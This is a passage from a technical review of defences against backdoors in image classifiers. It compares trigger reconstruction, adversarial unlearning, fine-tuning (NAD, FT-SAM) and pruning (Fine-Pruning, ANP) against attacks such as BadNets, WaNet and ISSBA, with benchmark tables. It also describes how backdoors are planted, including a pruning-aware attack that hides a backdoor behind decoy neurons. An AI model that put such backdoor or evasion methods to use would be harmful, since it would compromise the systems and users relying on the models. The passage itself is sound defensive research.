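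The repair also appears to depend on the pattern it reconstructs. In the reference setting, plain fine-tuning left ISSBA at 74.8%, while Neural Cleanse, with the same amount of clean training data, reduced it to 0.6%. The reconstructed pattern can evidently be close enough to the trigger for the network to unlearn both, even if the pattern looks meaningless to a person.

### Searching for more than patches

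Later methods replace the mask-and-pattern formula with more general ones. *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers* (2022) introduced FeatureRE, which applies the formula to features instead of pixels. Features are the numbers that a middle layer of the network computes from an image. A patch and a warp change the pixels in very different ways, but both have to change some features to values that lead to the target class.

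FeatureRE splits the network into a first part that turns images into features and a second part that turns features into a label. It then looks for a mask m and a pattern t in the feature space, which together define a set of feature vectors a:

H = {a : m ⊙ a = m ⊙ t}

The symbol ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication. For three features with m = (1, 0, 1) and t = (5, 2, 0), H contains every vector whose first entry is 5 and whose third is 0, whatever the second is. Such a flat set is called a hyperplane.

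At the same time, FeatureRE searches for a function F that transforms whole images, so F can be a warp or a patch. The transformed images must land close to H, and the feature mask must stay below a size limit. FeatureRE repeats this search for every label and flags a label as the target if its reconstructed trigger succeeds on more than 80% of images.

A function general enough to redraw an entire image could turn a truck into a realistic image of an airplane, and even a clean network would then give the target label. The limits on F and H have to prevent this without also excluding the attacker's trigger. The method also keeps a threshold, so a search that reaches 79% counts as a miss.

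UNICORN (2023) also treats the trigger's space as unknown. It learns a reversible transformation of the image and looks for a mask and pattern in the transformed version. BTI-DBF (2024) instead starts by identifying the features that the network needs for clean images. It then trains a generator to make images that preserve those features and change the others as much as possible, so it doesn't have to search class by class.

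### Unlearning without detection

I-BAU, from 2022, drops the detection step altogether. It treats repair as a contest between a change δ to the image and the network's weights θ:

minimise over θ: the largest average loss(f(x + δ), y) that any δ of limited size can cause

I-BAU's inner search finds one small perturbation, δ, that makes the network misclassify as many clean images as possible, into any class. The outer step adjusts the weights so that the network gives the true labels despite δ. The two steps alternate. Because the worst δ shifts whenever the weights do, I-BAU also estimates and accounts for that shift. This works well against a backdoor because the trigger is one of the easiest ways to cause many errors at once. The repair doesn't require any class to stand out, so it doesn't depend on passing a threshold test.

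However, I-BAU still uses the same δ for every image, so it cannot exactly represent a warp or noise that varies by image. Shared adversarial unlearning (SAU), a 2023 method, computes a separate change for each image. It searches for changes that mislead the original network and the partly repaired one in the same way, then trains the partly repaired network to stop being misled that way.

### Reconstructing the change inside the network

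In *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation*, Iwahana, Yamasaki and colleagues (2025) reconstruct only the trigger's effect on the latent representation, not the trigger itself. The latent representation is the list of numbers that the network passes to its last layer. That layer scores each class by multiplying the list by a set of weights and adding a constant, and the network predicts the class with the highest score.

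Let z_i be the latent representation of clean image i, and w_k the last layer's weights for class k. For every class k, the method finds the smallest shift s that would move all the clean images into that class:

minimise ½‖s‖² subject to (w_k − w_j) · (s + z_i) ≥ 0 for every image i and every other class j

The condition, which leaves out the constants, requires class k to score at least as high as class j after the shift. With 2,500 images and ten classes, there are 22,500 conditions, but only the image furthest from class k matters for each rival class, which leaves nine conditions.

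This is a convex problem with a single best answer that standard software can find. For a given network and set of images, the result doesn't depend on a random starting point, as it can with Neural Cleanse, which has to search through the whole network. The new search should therefore avoid one source of the instability that Wu and colleagues observed.

The class with an unusually small shift is the suspected target. Iwahana and colleagues score each class by how many standard deviations its shift lies from the average, with negative scores for shifts below it. The lowest possible score with ten classes is −3. On CIFAR-10, the target class scored −2.35 for BadNets and −2.91 for WaNet, while the lowest class in a clean network scored −1.48. The target class therefore stood out more with WaNet than with the BadNets patch.

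The threshold is a weak point because a defender with one suspicious network has no obvious way to choose it. It was −2 for CIFAR-10 but −3.5 for Tiny ImageNet, where even a clean network had a class that scored −2.45, so a threshold of −2 would have flagged it as backdoored.

Iwahana and colleagues repair the network by fine-tuning it on clean images to classify them correctly, both as they are and with the target class's shift added. The table shows their results for this method and for SAU on CIFAR-10, with a ResNet-18 network and 10% poisoning. Each cell gives the ASR, then clean accuracy, in percent.

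| Trigger | No repair | Latent reconstruction | SAU |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 100.0 / 93.8 | 10.9 / 92.0 | 1.3 / 85.8 |
| Blended | 99.9 / 93.3 | 1.7 / 91.8 | 0.8 / 90.7 |
| Input-aware | 98.8 / 93.6 | 0.4 / 92.4 | 0.6 / 90.2 |
| WaNet | 99.6 / 93.4 | 0.5 / 92.4 | 1.6 / 91.5 |

Of the four triggers, the visible patch was the hardest for latent reconstruction to remove, and the warp was among the easiest. The same held on a larger network, ResNet-50, where the ASR fell to 4.7% for BadNets and 0.7% for WaNet. SAU removed the patch more thoroughly but lowered clean accuracy by 8 points. The BadNets trigger here was a picture of a sunflower, not BackdoorBench's white square, so these scores aren't directly comparable with the benchmark's. Iwahana and colleagues also don't report robust accuracy, so it is unclear how many triggered images the repaired models classified correctly.

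One of their side experiments bears on the main weakness of Neural Cleanse. They skipped the detection step and used the shift of a randomly chosen class at each training step. The ASR still fell to 16.1% for BadNets and 2.2% for WaNet, with average clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 90.6% instead of 92.2%. Accuracy dropped more on Tiny ImageNet, averaging 53.8% instead of 58.9%, and Input-aware kept an ASR of 20.2%. When there are few classes, losing a point or two of accuracy may be better than relying on a threshold that can prevent the repair entirely.

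The method assumes a single target class, and Iwahana and colleagues leave attacks with several targets to future work. Their proof that a suitable shift exists also requires the latent representation to have at least as many dimensions as there are classes. ResNet-18 has 512 dimensions, so the proof covers Tiny ImageNet, with 200 classes, but not ImageNet-1K, with 1,000.

### The missing test on ISSBA

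Iwahana and colleagues tested six attacks, but not ISSBA. The closest substitute is Input-aware, whose pattern also differs from image to image. The method removed the Input-aware backdoor almost completely on CIFAR-10, so different pixel patterns can evidently produce a similar shift near the end of the network.

Beatrix, the method of Ma and colleagues, gives a reason for caution. It is a detector that checks images as they reach a deployed network, so it doesn't repair anything. For each class it records how strongly pairs of features rise and fall together on clean images, using a table of their products called a Gram matrix, and it raises an alarm when a new image breaks the usual pattern. Against sample-specific backdoors, for which Ma and colleagues used ISSBA and Input-aware, it reached an F1 score of 91.1%, compared with 36.9% for the best earlier detector. (F1 combines the share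 of alarms that are correct with the share of triggered images caught.)

ISSBA therefore leaves a trace in the features. But Ma and colleagues argue that average feature values separate triggered from clean images less well for such attacks than for a fixed trigger, so Beatrix measures how features vary together. Latent reconstruction uses a single shift for all images, which was enough for Input-aware but may fit ISSBA less well.

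## Fine-tuning on clean data

The repairs described so far search for something that acts like the trigger and then train the network to ignore it. In plain fine-tuning, the defender skips the search and continues training the suspect network on a small set of clean, correctly labelled images, hoping the backdoor fades. This is the simplest repair, and researchers routinely use it as the baseline for more elaborate ones.

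### Why clean images barely touch a backdoor

Fine-tuning adjusts the weights to minimise

average loss(f(x), y) over the clean images

where f is the network, x an image and y its true label. The trigger appears nowhere in this formula. A network that labels every clean image correctly and every triggered image "airplane" already has a very low loss, so training has almost no reason to change it.

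Suppose a network computes its airplane score as 2 × (evidence of wings) + 5 × (evidence of the patch). Training changes a weight in proportion to the number it multiplies. The evidence of the patch is 0 on clean images, so the weight of 5 doesn't change however many the defender uses. Training on a truck image that has the patch and the label "truck" would lower that weight immediately. Neural Cleanse supplies roughly this kind of example when its search succeeds.

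In real networks, a backdoor relies partly on weights that also process ordinary images, so fine-tuning on clean images can accidentally damage it. Whether the backdoor survives depends on how far the weights move and how much they can change before it stops working.

Fine-tuning on clean data usually doesn't move a network's weights far, partly because it makes few updates. In the reference setting, it goes through 2,500 images 100 times in batches of 256, which is about 1,000 updates, compared with about 39,000 when BackdoorBench trains a network on poisoned data. Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2023) suggest in *Enhancing Fine-Tuning based Backdoor Defense with Sharpness-Aware Minimization* that the weights also change little because the network already fits clean images well.

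To check this, they fine-tuned a network with a Blended backdoor. The ASR fell only from 97.7% to 82.2%. They then measured the weight norm (the square root of the sum of squared weights) of each of the 512 neurons in the last convolutional layer. Most norms had barely changed. The gradients, which set the size and direction of each update, were tiny, and about as small for neurons that reacted strongly to the trigger as for the rest.

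This explains why fine-tuning is weak, but not why it sometimes works. Zhu and colleagues found equally slight changes in the norms for all ten attacks they examined, including BadNets and WaNet, which plain fine-tuning usually removes. A neuron's weights can change direction without changing their norm, and smaller changes may be enough to remove some backdoors.

### Learning from a fine-tuned copy

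In *Neural Attention Distillation*, Li, Lyu and colleagues (2021) proposed a method, NAD, meant to make repair more effective with the same clean images. The defender fine-tunes a copy of the suspect network and freezes it as a "teacher". The defender then trains the original network, the "student", on the same images to give the true labels and to respond most strongly in the same parts of each image as the teacher.

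NAD compares those responses through attention maps. A middle layer of a convolutional network outputs a stack of grids, called channels, each recording how strongly some feature appears at each location. NAD squares the values and adds them across channels to get one grid per layer, the attention map. If three channels have the values 3, −1 and 2 at some location, the map's value there is 9 + 1 + 4 = 14. Squaring emphasises the strongest responses, which may include those of backdoor neurons.

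With A_T and A_S for the teacher's and student's maps of the same image, the student minimises

average[ loss(student(x), y) + β · Σ over layers ‖ A_T/‖A_T‖ − A_S/‖A_S‖ ‖ ]

Dividing each map by its length removes the overall strength of the responses and keeps only their pattern. β sets the weight of the maps relative to the labels.

The teacher is just the same backdoored network after plain fine-tuning, which is an obvious weakness. If fine-tuning hardly changed the network, the student's maps will nearly match the teacher's from the start, and the extra term will have little to correct.

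In the original tests, however, NAD lowered the average ASR across six attacks from 99.0% to 7.2%, while plain fine-tuning lowered it to 37.4%. For Blended, the ASR was 4.0% after NAD and 36.6% after fine-tuning. The six attacks did not include WaNet or ISSBA, and Li, Lyu and colleagues set β separately for each attack, whereas BackdoorBench fixes it in advance.

### The reference setting in 2022

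The table gives, in percent, the results Wu and colleagues published in 2022. The visibility and pattern labels come from their 2024 edition.

| Trigger | Visibility | Pattern across images | ASR before | ASR after fine-tuning | ASR after NAD | Robust accuracy after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | visible | same | 95.0 | 1.5 | 2.1 | 89.4 |
| Input-aware | visible | varies | 98.3 | 1.7 | 1.7 | 90.5 |
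| Blended | invisible | same | 99.9 | 96.1 | 97.7 | 3.6 |
| LF | invisible | same | 99.3 | 78.4 | 47.8 | 19.4 |
| ISSBA | invisible | varies | 97.9 | 74.8 | 77.4 | 23.3 |
| WaNet | invisible | varies | 89.7 | 17.1 | 23.0 | 78.3 |

Both of the main invisible backdoors were harder to remove than the BadNets patch. After fine-tuning, WaNet's warp still worked on 17.1% of images, more than ten times the rate for BadNets, and ISSBA's noise still worked on about three quarters. But the two invisible attacks differed by 58 percentage points, while WaNet and the patch differed by only 16. Knowing that a trigger is invisible and sample-specific therefore does little to help predict whether its backdoor will survive.

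Whether a trigger varies from sample to sample does not predict whether fine-tuning removes it. Fine-tuning removed one of the three fixed triggers, and among the sample-specific ones it removed Input-aware and most of WaNet but not ISSBA. Visibility is a better predictor, with WaNet as the exception, but it is probably a proxy for another factor, such as how the attacker trained the network.

Where fine-tuning worked, the model mostly assigned triggered images to their true class rather than to a different wrong class. For WaNet, ASR and robust accuracy add up to 95.4%, so fewer than 5% of triggered images received a different wrong label.

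A defender could not have told from clean accuracy that a repair had failed. Clean accuracy fell by 1.4 points for BadNets, where the repair worked, and by less than a point for Blended, LF and ISSBA, where it failed. The fine-tuned ISSBA network still classified 92.1% of clean images correctly.

NAD helped substantially only with LF here. Its results for ISSBA and WaNet were slightly worse than those of plain fine-tuning, though differences of a few points between single runs may be due to chance. The fixed β could explain part of the gap between these results and the original ones. The original tests also used a different network, WideResNet-16-1, which classified only about 81% to 86% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly before repair, so fine-tuning may have had more to change.

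### Sharpness-aware fine-tuning

Zhu and colleagues wanted clean images to exert a stronger pull on the weights. Their method, FT-SAM, adapts sharpness-aware minimisation, a training technique that looks for weights whose neighbours also perform well. Plain fine-tuning asks whether the network classifies clean images correctly. FT-SAM asks whether it would still do so after the most damaging small change ε to its weights w:

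minimise over w: the largest L(w + ε) that any ε within the budget can cause

budget: Σ (ε_i / w_i)² ≤ ρ²

L is the average loss on clean images, and ρ sets the size of the budget. The budget measures each change relative to the weight it alters, so large weights can move further than small ones. Each training step approximates the worst change instead of searching for it exactly:

1. Compute the gradient g of the loss on a batch of clean images.
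2. Shift every weight in the direction that increases the loss, by ε_i = ρ · w_i² g_i / √(Σ w_j² g_j²).
3. Compute the gradient again at these shifted weights.
4. Go back to the original weights and update them with the new gradient.

Step 2 uses the squared weight, so a weight of 0.4 shifts 16 times as far as a weight of 0.1 with the same gradient. FT-SAM therefore disturbs neurons with large weight norms the most. Zhu and colleagues found that these neurons tended to react most strongly to the trigger in all ten attacks.

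The disturbance makes the network worse at classifying clean images, which gives training an error to correct. The measured gradients were much larger than under plain fine-tuning, and they were larger for neurons that reacted more strongly to the trigger. After repair, the weight norms had shrunk, most of all in the neurons tied to the backdoor.

FT-SAM does not require guessing the trigger's shape, so triggers that warp the image or add image-specific noise pose no special difficulty. But it depends on the backdoor being in neurons with large weights, which an attacker who controls training could try to prevent.

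### The 2023 rerun

Zhu and colleagues trained new backdoored networks on BackdoorBench's code and reran the repairs with the same dataset, network architecture, poisoning ratio and amount of clean data. The table shows the ASR in percent.

| Trigger | Before | Fine-tuning | NAD | FT-SAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 93.8 | 1.7 | 2.0 | 1.6 |
| Input-aware | 98.4 | 65.9 | 10.4 | 1.1 |
| Blended | 97.7 | 82.2 | 55.0 | 4.9 |
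| LF | 99.1 | 93.9 | 75.5 | 3.8 |
| ISSBA | 97.1 | 90.0 | 70.8 | 2.8 |
| WaNet | 98.9 | 1.3 | 0.7 | 1.0 |

Under plain fine-tuning, the contrast between ISSBA and WaNet became even sharper. Fine-tuning barely weakened ISSBA but removed WaNet, even though WaNet's backdoor started out stronger than in 2022. WaNet's 1.3% and the patch's 1.7% are both close to what a network without a backdoor would score. The rerun therefore supports the claim that ISSBA outlasts the patch, but undermines the same claim about WaNet. Fine-tuning also removed BadNets and WaNet on Tiny ImageNet, but left ISSBA at 92.1%.

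The result for Input-aware changed most, from 1.7% in 2022 to 65.9% in 2023. Fine-tuning raised the 2022 network's clean accuracy from 90.7% to 93.1%, while the 2023 network started at 94.0% and had no room to improve. This fits the idea that a well-trained network hardly changes during fine-tuning, though one pair of runs can't establish it. The 2022 success was also fragile, since the same backdoor survived almost intact at a 5% poisoning ratio.

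The rerun isn't fully independent evidence, because both papers use the same code and have the same corresponding author, Baoyuan Wu, who leads the BackdoorBench group. It also used some different settings. For instance, its Blended trigger was half as strong, which may be why fine-tuning removed a little more of that backdoor.

FT-SAM almost eliminated the differences between triggers. All six ended with attack success rates below 5%, and clean accuracy never fell by more than two points. Blended, LF and ISSBA still had the three highest rates, but an ISSBA backdoor that works on 2.8% of images is of little use to an attacker. ISSBA evidently resists plain fine-tuning but isn't hard to remove in general.

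Zhu and colleagues set ρ to 2 for CIFAR-10 and to 8 for two other datasets. They report that a wide range of values worked, but that very small ones sometimes left part of a hard-to-remove backdoor in place.

They also varied the number of clean images. This table shows the ASR after each repair, in percent.

| Trigger | Fine-tuning, 500 images | Fine-tuning, 5,000 images | FT-SAM, 500 images | FT-SAM, 5,000 images |
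|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 6.1 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| ISSBA | 94.9 | 65.3 | 1.5 | 2.6 |
| WaNet | 9.8 | 1.5 | 0.9 | 0.8 |

Increasing the clean data from 500 to 5,000 images helped plain fine-tuning, but ISSBA still worked on two thirds of images. Some of the benefit may come from extra weight updates, since 100 passes through the data in batches of 256 give about 200 updates with 500 images and about 2,000 with 5,000.

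FT-SAM removed all three backdoors with only 500 images, but clean accuracy fell somewhat more, by 2.9 points for BadNets, 1.8 for ISSBA and 2.0 for WaNet.

### Newer tests

Two repair papers from 2025 compare their own methods with FT-SAM but not with plain fine-tuning. They can show whether FT-SAM's results are similar in other experiments, but they don't directly retest the 2022 ranking.

Iwahana and colleagues, who reconstruct the trigger's effect inside the network, tested FT-SAM and FST, another fine-tuning method from 2023, on CIFAR-10 and German traffic signs. The table shows the ASR after repair, in percent, at a 10% poisoning ratio. Before repair, the ASR was at least 97% in every case.

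| Trigger | FT-SAM, CIFAR-10 | FST, CIFAR-10 | FT-SAM, traffic signs | FST, traffic signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 2.8 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Blended | 4.5 | 36.2 | 60.8 | 17.7 |
| Input-aware | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| WaNet | 1.3 | 2.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

A separate group's CIFAR-10 results for FT-SAM closely match those its inventors reported. On traffic signs, the order of BadNets and WaNet reversed. FT-SAM removed WaNet's warp but left BadNets' patch working on every image. FST did the same on both datasets.

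The sunflower patch in these tests may be harder to unlearn than BackdoorBench's plain white square, but that can't be the whole explanation, because FT-SAM removed the sunflower on CIFAR-10. The near-total removal of BadNets in the reference setting doesn't generalise to all visible patches. The tests didn't include ISSBA, so they don't show whether FT-SAM would also struggle with it on traffic signs.

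*Backdoor Mitigation via Invertible Pruning Masks* (Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues, 2025) includes ISSBA among eight BackdoorBench attacks, which it combines with four networks, three datasets and three poisoning ratios for a total of 288 cases. With 100 clean images per class, FT-SAM left a median ASR of 3.3%, and the median loss of clean accuracy was zero. With two images per class, the median ASR was 4.6%, but this partly reflects damage to the network, which lost a median 19% of its clean accuracy and recovered the true labels of far fewer triggered images.

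Because a median can also hide a minority of complete failures, like the patch on traffic signs, Dunnett and colleagues looked at the attacks separately. FT-SAM and the other leading methods, including the pruning method they propose, struggled with broadly the same triggers, especially in recovering true labels. They name Blended, LF, ISSBA and SIG (a pattern of faint stripes) as the difficult ones. The first three are also the ones that mostly survived plain fine-tuning in 2022, and WaNet is in neither group.

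## Pruning suspect neurons

Plain fine-tuning often fails because clean images barely activate the neurons behind a backdoor. Pruning relies on the same fact. The defender deletes neurons that stay nearly inactive on clean images, assuming that some of them respond only to the trigger. In a convolutional network, deleting a neuron means removing one of a layer's output channels.

### Removing quiet neurons

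Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018), in *Fine-Pruning*, built a defence on something that two of them had already noticed while working on BadNets: triggered images activate neurons that stay silent on clean ones. They found the same pattern in a face-recognition network whose trigger was a pair of sunglasses, and in a network that recognises spoken digits. The pruning step works like this:

1. Run clean images through the network and record the average output of each neuron in the last convolutional layer.
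2. Delete the neuron with the lowest average.
3. Measure clean accuracy, and go back to step 2 unless it has fallen below a limit set in advance.

Suppose the layer has four neurons and the defender has four clean images. Two backdoored networks, P and Q, behave identically on clean images but respond to their triggers through different neurons.

| Neuron | Outputs on clean images | Average | Output with trigger, network P | Output with trigger, network Q |
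|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0, 0.2, 0, 0 | 0.05 | 3.0 | 0.1 |
| C | 0, 1.2, 0, 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 1.9 |
| D | 1.0, 0, 2.0, 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 2.6 |

The defender deletes A, which changes nothing, and then B, but stops there because deleting C would hurt clean accuracy. Deleting B removes the backdoor in network P, which depended on it, but not the one in network Q, which works by making C and D respond more strongly than usual. The defender has no triggered images and sees the same averages and accuracy in both cases, so they can't tell which repair worked.

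In the three networks that Liu and colleagues tested, the attack success rate (ASR) dropped sharply only after they had pruned between 68% and 82% of the layer's neurons, when clean accuracy was still close to its original level. A defender can't see when the backdoor fails, so Liu and colleagues stopped pruning once clean accuracy had dropped by more than 4%. By then the ASR had fallen from 99% to 0% for faces, from 77% to 13% for speech, and from 98% to 35% for traffic signs. The traffic-sign attack was harder to defend against because it had no target class and any wrong label counted as a success.

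### Why pruning needs fine-tuning

An attacker who expects pruning can deliberately build a network like Q. Liu and colleagues trained a clean network, deleted its least active neurons, and then trained it on poisoned data, so the backdoor had to form in the active neurons that remained. They then restored the deleted neurons as decoys, with lowered biases to keep their activity low. A defender who prunes this network deletes the decoys first. On face recognition, the ASR fell only after clean accuracy had dropped below 23%.

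This attack requires control of training, so someone who only supplies poisoned data, as in ISSBA, can't carry it out. But it shows that a backdoor doesn't need dedicated neurons.

Fine-Pruning therefore adds a second step, in which the defender fine-tunes the pruned network on clean images. If the backdoor is in neurons that clean images rarely activate, pruning removes it and fine-tuning recovers the clean accuracy lost to pruning. If the backdoor shares neurons that clean images do activate, fine-tuning can change those neurons. The table shows the ASR in percent.

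| Task | Attack | No repair | Fine-tuning | Fine-Pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | ordinary | 100.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Faces | pruning-aware | 99.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Speech | ordinary | 77.0 | 43.5 | 2.0 |
| Speech | pruning-aware | 78.0 | 52.0 | 0.0 |
| Traffic signs | ordinary | 99.1 | 92.1 | 28.8 |
| Traffic signs | pruning-aware | 89.9 | 41.9 | 36.6 |

Fine-Pruning did at least as well as fine-tuning in every row, and clean accuracy never fell by more than 0.4 points. Liu and colleagues did not claim a guarantee. An attacker might find starting weights from which fine-tuning leads to a nearby solution that still contains the backdoor.

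### The inventors' tests on WaNet and ISSBA

Nguyen and Tran gradually pruned the least active neurons in one layer of their WaNet networks for digits, CIFAR-10, traffic signs and celebrity faces. Clean accuracy was never considerably higher than the attack success rate on any dataset. When pruning weakened the backdoor, it also reduced clean accuracy about as much. In discussing another defence, they suggest that WaNet, unlike older attacks, doesn't rely on a few dominant backdoor neurons.

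Li and colleagues pruned the last convolutional layer of ResNet-18 networks trained on their ImageNet subset and their face dataset. After they pruned 20% of the neurons, ISSBA's ASR was still above 95% on both datasets, while BadNets' had dropped steeply and Blended's was below 10%. On VGG-16, another convolutional network, Blended withstood more pruning on ImageNet, but its ASR was below 10% once 60% of the neurons were gone, while ISSBA's remained above 95%.

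Their explanation is that a network needs only a few independent neurons to recognise a simple, fixed pattern, whereas a complicated trigger that differs from image to image may require neurons that also process clean images, as in network Q. They offered this as a probable reason and did not measure how many neurons serve both purposes. WaNet's result suggests that variation between images isn't the only reason, since its warp is the same for every image.

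### The benchmark disagrees

BackdoorBench produced a different ranking in the reference setting. The table gives Wu and colleagues' results in percent, with the ASR after plain fine-tuning for comparison.

| Trigger | ASR before | ASR after fine-tuning alone | ASR after Fine-Pruning | Robust accuracy after Fine-Pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 95.0 | 1.5 | 57.1 | 41.6 |
| Input-aware | 98.3 | 1.7 | 0.04 | 44.5 |
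| Blended | 99.9 | 96.1 | 99.3 | 0.7 |
| LF | 99.3 | 78.4 | 99.0 | 1.0 |
| ISSBA | 97.9 | 74.8 | 83.5 | 15.4 |
| WaNet | 89.7 | 17.1 | 1.1 | 69.7 |

Pruning almost eliminated the WaNet backdoor, although its inventors had been unable to prune it away. The BadNets patch still worked on more than half of the images, although its success rate had fallen sharply in the ISSBA paper's test. Only the ISSBA result matched what the attack's inventors had reported.

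Fine-tuning is an obvious candidate for the cause. The WaNet and ISSBA papers both report testing Fine-Pruning, but describe only its pruning step, applied to one layer. The benchmark also prunes the last layer, then fine-tunes on 2,500 clean images.

This explanation fits WaNet well. Fine-tuning alone removed most of the backdoor here and nearly all of it in the 2023 rerun by Zhu and colleagues, so pruning was not essential, and the inventors' and the benchmark's results can both be right. The explanation also accounts for ISSBA, which survived pruning in one test, fine-tuning in another, and the combination in a third.

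Against BadNets, pruning followed by fine-tuning left far more of the backdoor in the benchmark than pruning alone did in Li and colleagues' test, although adding a second repair step should leave less. Patch size is an unlikely reason, because the patch covered about 0.8% of the image in their test and 0.9% in the benchmark. Fine-tuning without pruning reduced BadNets to 1.5%, so pruning first made the outcome much worse.

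Plain fine-tuning changed clean accuracy more than Fine-Pruning did for all six triggers. For BadNets, accuracy fell by 1.4 points after fine-tuning and by 0.01 points after Fine-Pruning. For WaNet, it rose by 2.2 and 0.2 points respectively. So the fine-tuning inside Fine-Pruning may have altered the networks less, and therefore disturbed the patch backdoor less. Wu and colleagues list the same number of passes and the same batch size for both methods, but they don't list the starting learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the weights.

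Blended is easier to explain because the name covers two very different triggers, a faint corner square in Li and colleagues' work and a full-image cat in the benchmark.

A third set of results makes the benchmark's BadNets score look even less typical. *Adversarial Neuron Pruning Purifies Backdoored Deep Models* (Wu and Wang, 2021) tested Fine-Pruning on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18 and 500 clean images. Averaged over five runs, Fine-Pruning left BadNets at 5.3%, Input-aware at 20.7% and Blended at 65.4%. BadNets was easier to remove than Input-aware, the reverse of the benchmark's order. Halving the benchmark's poisoning ratio also puts BadNets below WaNet. The benchmark's 57.1% for BadNets comes from a single run under one set of conditions, which is not enough to conclude that patches resist pruning better than warps do.

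### Low attack success without recovery

Fine-Pruning looks less effective when judged by how many triggered images get their true label, shown in the last column of the benchmark table. After repair, the network assigned only 0.04% of images with the Input-aware trigger to the attacker's class, but it gave just 44.5% their true label and misclassified the remaining 55% as other classes. For WaNet, 69.7% of triggered images got their true label and 29% got a wrong label that the attacker had not chosen.

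The triggers left enough information in the images for fine-tuning alone to recover the true label for 90.5% of Input-aware images and 78.3% of WaNet images. On WaNet, Fine-Pruning reduced the attack success rate by 16 points more than fine-tuning did, but its robust accuracy was almost 9 points lower.

An ASR of 0.04% is a little suspicious, because a network that no longer responded to the trigger should have an ASR only somewhat under 1%. The much lower rate suggests that the trigger still affected the network, but now pushed images away from "airplane" and towards other classes. Pruning may have cut the link between the trigger and the target class without removing the network's response to the trigger.

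The defence effectiveness rating (DER) does not include robust accuracy, so it does not show this problem. Against the Input-aware attack, Fine-Pruning has a DER of 0.99 and fine-tuning 0.98, but their robust improvement rates are 0.71 and 0.94.

The gap was widest for the label-consistent attack, a clean-label attack also in the benchmark. Fine-Pruning reduced its attack success rate from 99.9% to 0.4%, but robust accuracy rose only to 13.3%. The repaired network still classified 89.5% of clean images correctly.

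### Adversarial Neuron Pruning

Adversarial Neuron Pruning (ANP), the method that Wu and Wang propose, replaces the search for quiet neurons with a search for sensitive ones. It slightly disturbs each neuron's weights and bias (a constant that the neuron adds to its weighted inputs):

output = φ((1 + δ) · w·h + (1 + ξ) · b)

Here w·h is the weighted sum of the neuron's inputs, b is the bias, and φ is the activation function, which in these networks turns negative values into zero. The disturbances δ and ξ must stay between −ε and ε.

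A small change to a neuron's weights and bias can sharply increase its output, even if the neuron is nearly inactive on clean images. Suppose w·h is 2.0 and b is −1.9 on a typical clean image, so the output is 0.1. If the weights and bias can each change by up to a fraction ε = 0.4 of their values, then increasing the weights by δ = 0.4 and
shrinking the bias with ξ = −0.4 raises the output to 2.8 − 1.14 = 1.66, more than sixteen times as much. Under the same limit, a neuron with the same w·h and a bias of 0.1 can rise only from 2.1 to 2.94.

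Wu and Wang searched for the weight disturbances that caused the most errors on clean images in three ResNet-18 networks: a clean one, one with a BadNets backdoor and one with an Input-aware backdoor. For the same ε, the backdoored networks always made more errors. They mostly misclassified images as the attacker's class, while the clean network mainly chose a different class when it made errors. Disturbing the weights can thus produce the backdoor's behaviour without the trigger, whether that trigger is a patch, a warp or noise.

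ANP gives each neuron a mask m between 0 and 1, which scales its weights, and then solves

minimise over m: α · L(m ⊙ w, b) + (1 − α) · the largest L((m + δ) ⊙ w, (1 + ξ) ⊙ b) that any allowed δ and ξ can cause

L is the average loss on clean images, and ⊙ multiplies each neuron's weights by its own number. The first term preserves clean accuracy. The second rewards masks that leave the network stable under the worst disturbance, which pushes the masks of sensitive neurons towards 0. A small α favours removing the backdoor over preserving accuracy, and the recommended values are α = 0.2 and ε = 0.4. Training alternates between the two sides:

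1. Start with every mask at 1.
2. Take a batch of clean images and move δ and ξ in the direction that increases the loss.
3. Adjust the masks to reduce the combined loss, and repeat from step 2.
4. At the end, delete every neuron whose mask is below a threshold and restore all the others to full strength.

FT-SAM, the sharpness-aware fine-tuning method, also trains the network to withstand the most damaging change to its weights, but it adjusts all the weights, whereas ANP only learns which neurons to keep. A ResNet-18 has 4,810 neurons and 11 million weights, so ANP has far fewer values to learn and can work with little clean data.

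With 500 images, ANP reduced the ASR to 0.5% for both BadNets and Blended, and to 0.9% for Input-aware. Clean accuracy fell by an average of 1.5 points across the six attacks tested, which did not include WaNet or ISSBA.

Wu and colleagues did include them. This table shows their results for ANP in the reference setting, in percent.

| Trigger | ASR after ANP | Clean accuracy before | Clean accuracy after | Robust accuracy after |
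|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 0.7 | 91.3 | 84.2 | 84.0 |
| Input-aware | 1.6 | 90.7 | 90.4 | 87.0 |
| Blended | 2.2 | 93.5 | 86.6 | 61.2 |
| LF | 0.6 | 93.2 | 85.2 | 82.7 |
| ISSBA | 0.4 | 92.9 | 86.5 | 79.9 |
| WaNet | 0.4 | 91.3 | 85.7 | 86.5 |

ANP nearly eliminated the patch, warp and steganographic noise backdoors. ISSBA had survived both fine-tuning and Fine-Pruning, so its backdoor depends on neurons that a defender can remove, but not by selecting them for their average activation. ANP also recovered labels much better than Fine-Pruning did. Blended was the exception, with a low ASR but only 61.2% of triggered images labelled correctly. Robust accuracy can slightly exceed clean accuracy, as it does for WaNet, because the triggered test set contains no airplanes.

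ANP reduced clean accuracy by 7.2 points for BadNets, 6.3 for ISSBA and 5.5 for WaNet. The network attacked with ISSBA misclassified 7% of clean images before repair and over 13% after ANP had removed the backdoor. Part of this loss comes from the benchmark's settings, which allow both pruning methods to delete neurons until accuracy has fallen by up to 10% of its original value. Fine-Pruning can recover lost accuracy by fine-tuning afterwards, whereas ANP stops after pruning.

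The threshold in step 4 controls this trade-off, and no single value suits every trigger. Wu and colleagues varied it on CIFAR-10. For BadNets, a threshold of 0.2 left an ASR of 8.1% with 86.9% clean accuracy. At 0.4 the figures were 1.2% and 85.4%, and at 0.6 they were 0.07% and 70.3%. For Input-aware, raising the threshold from 0.2 to 0.6 increased the ASR from 2.4% to 8.6% and lowered clean accuracy from 90.6% to 85.8%.

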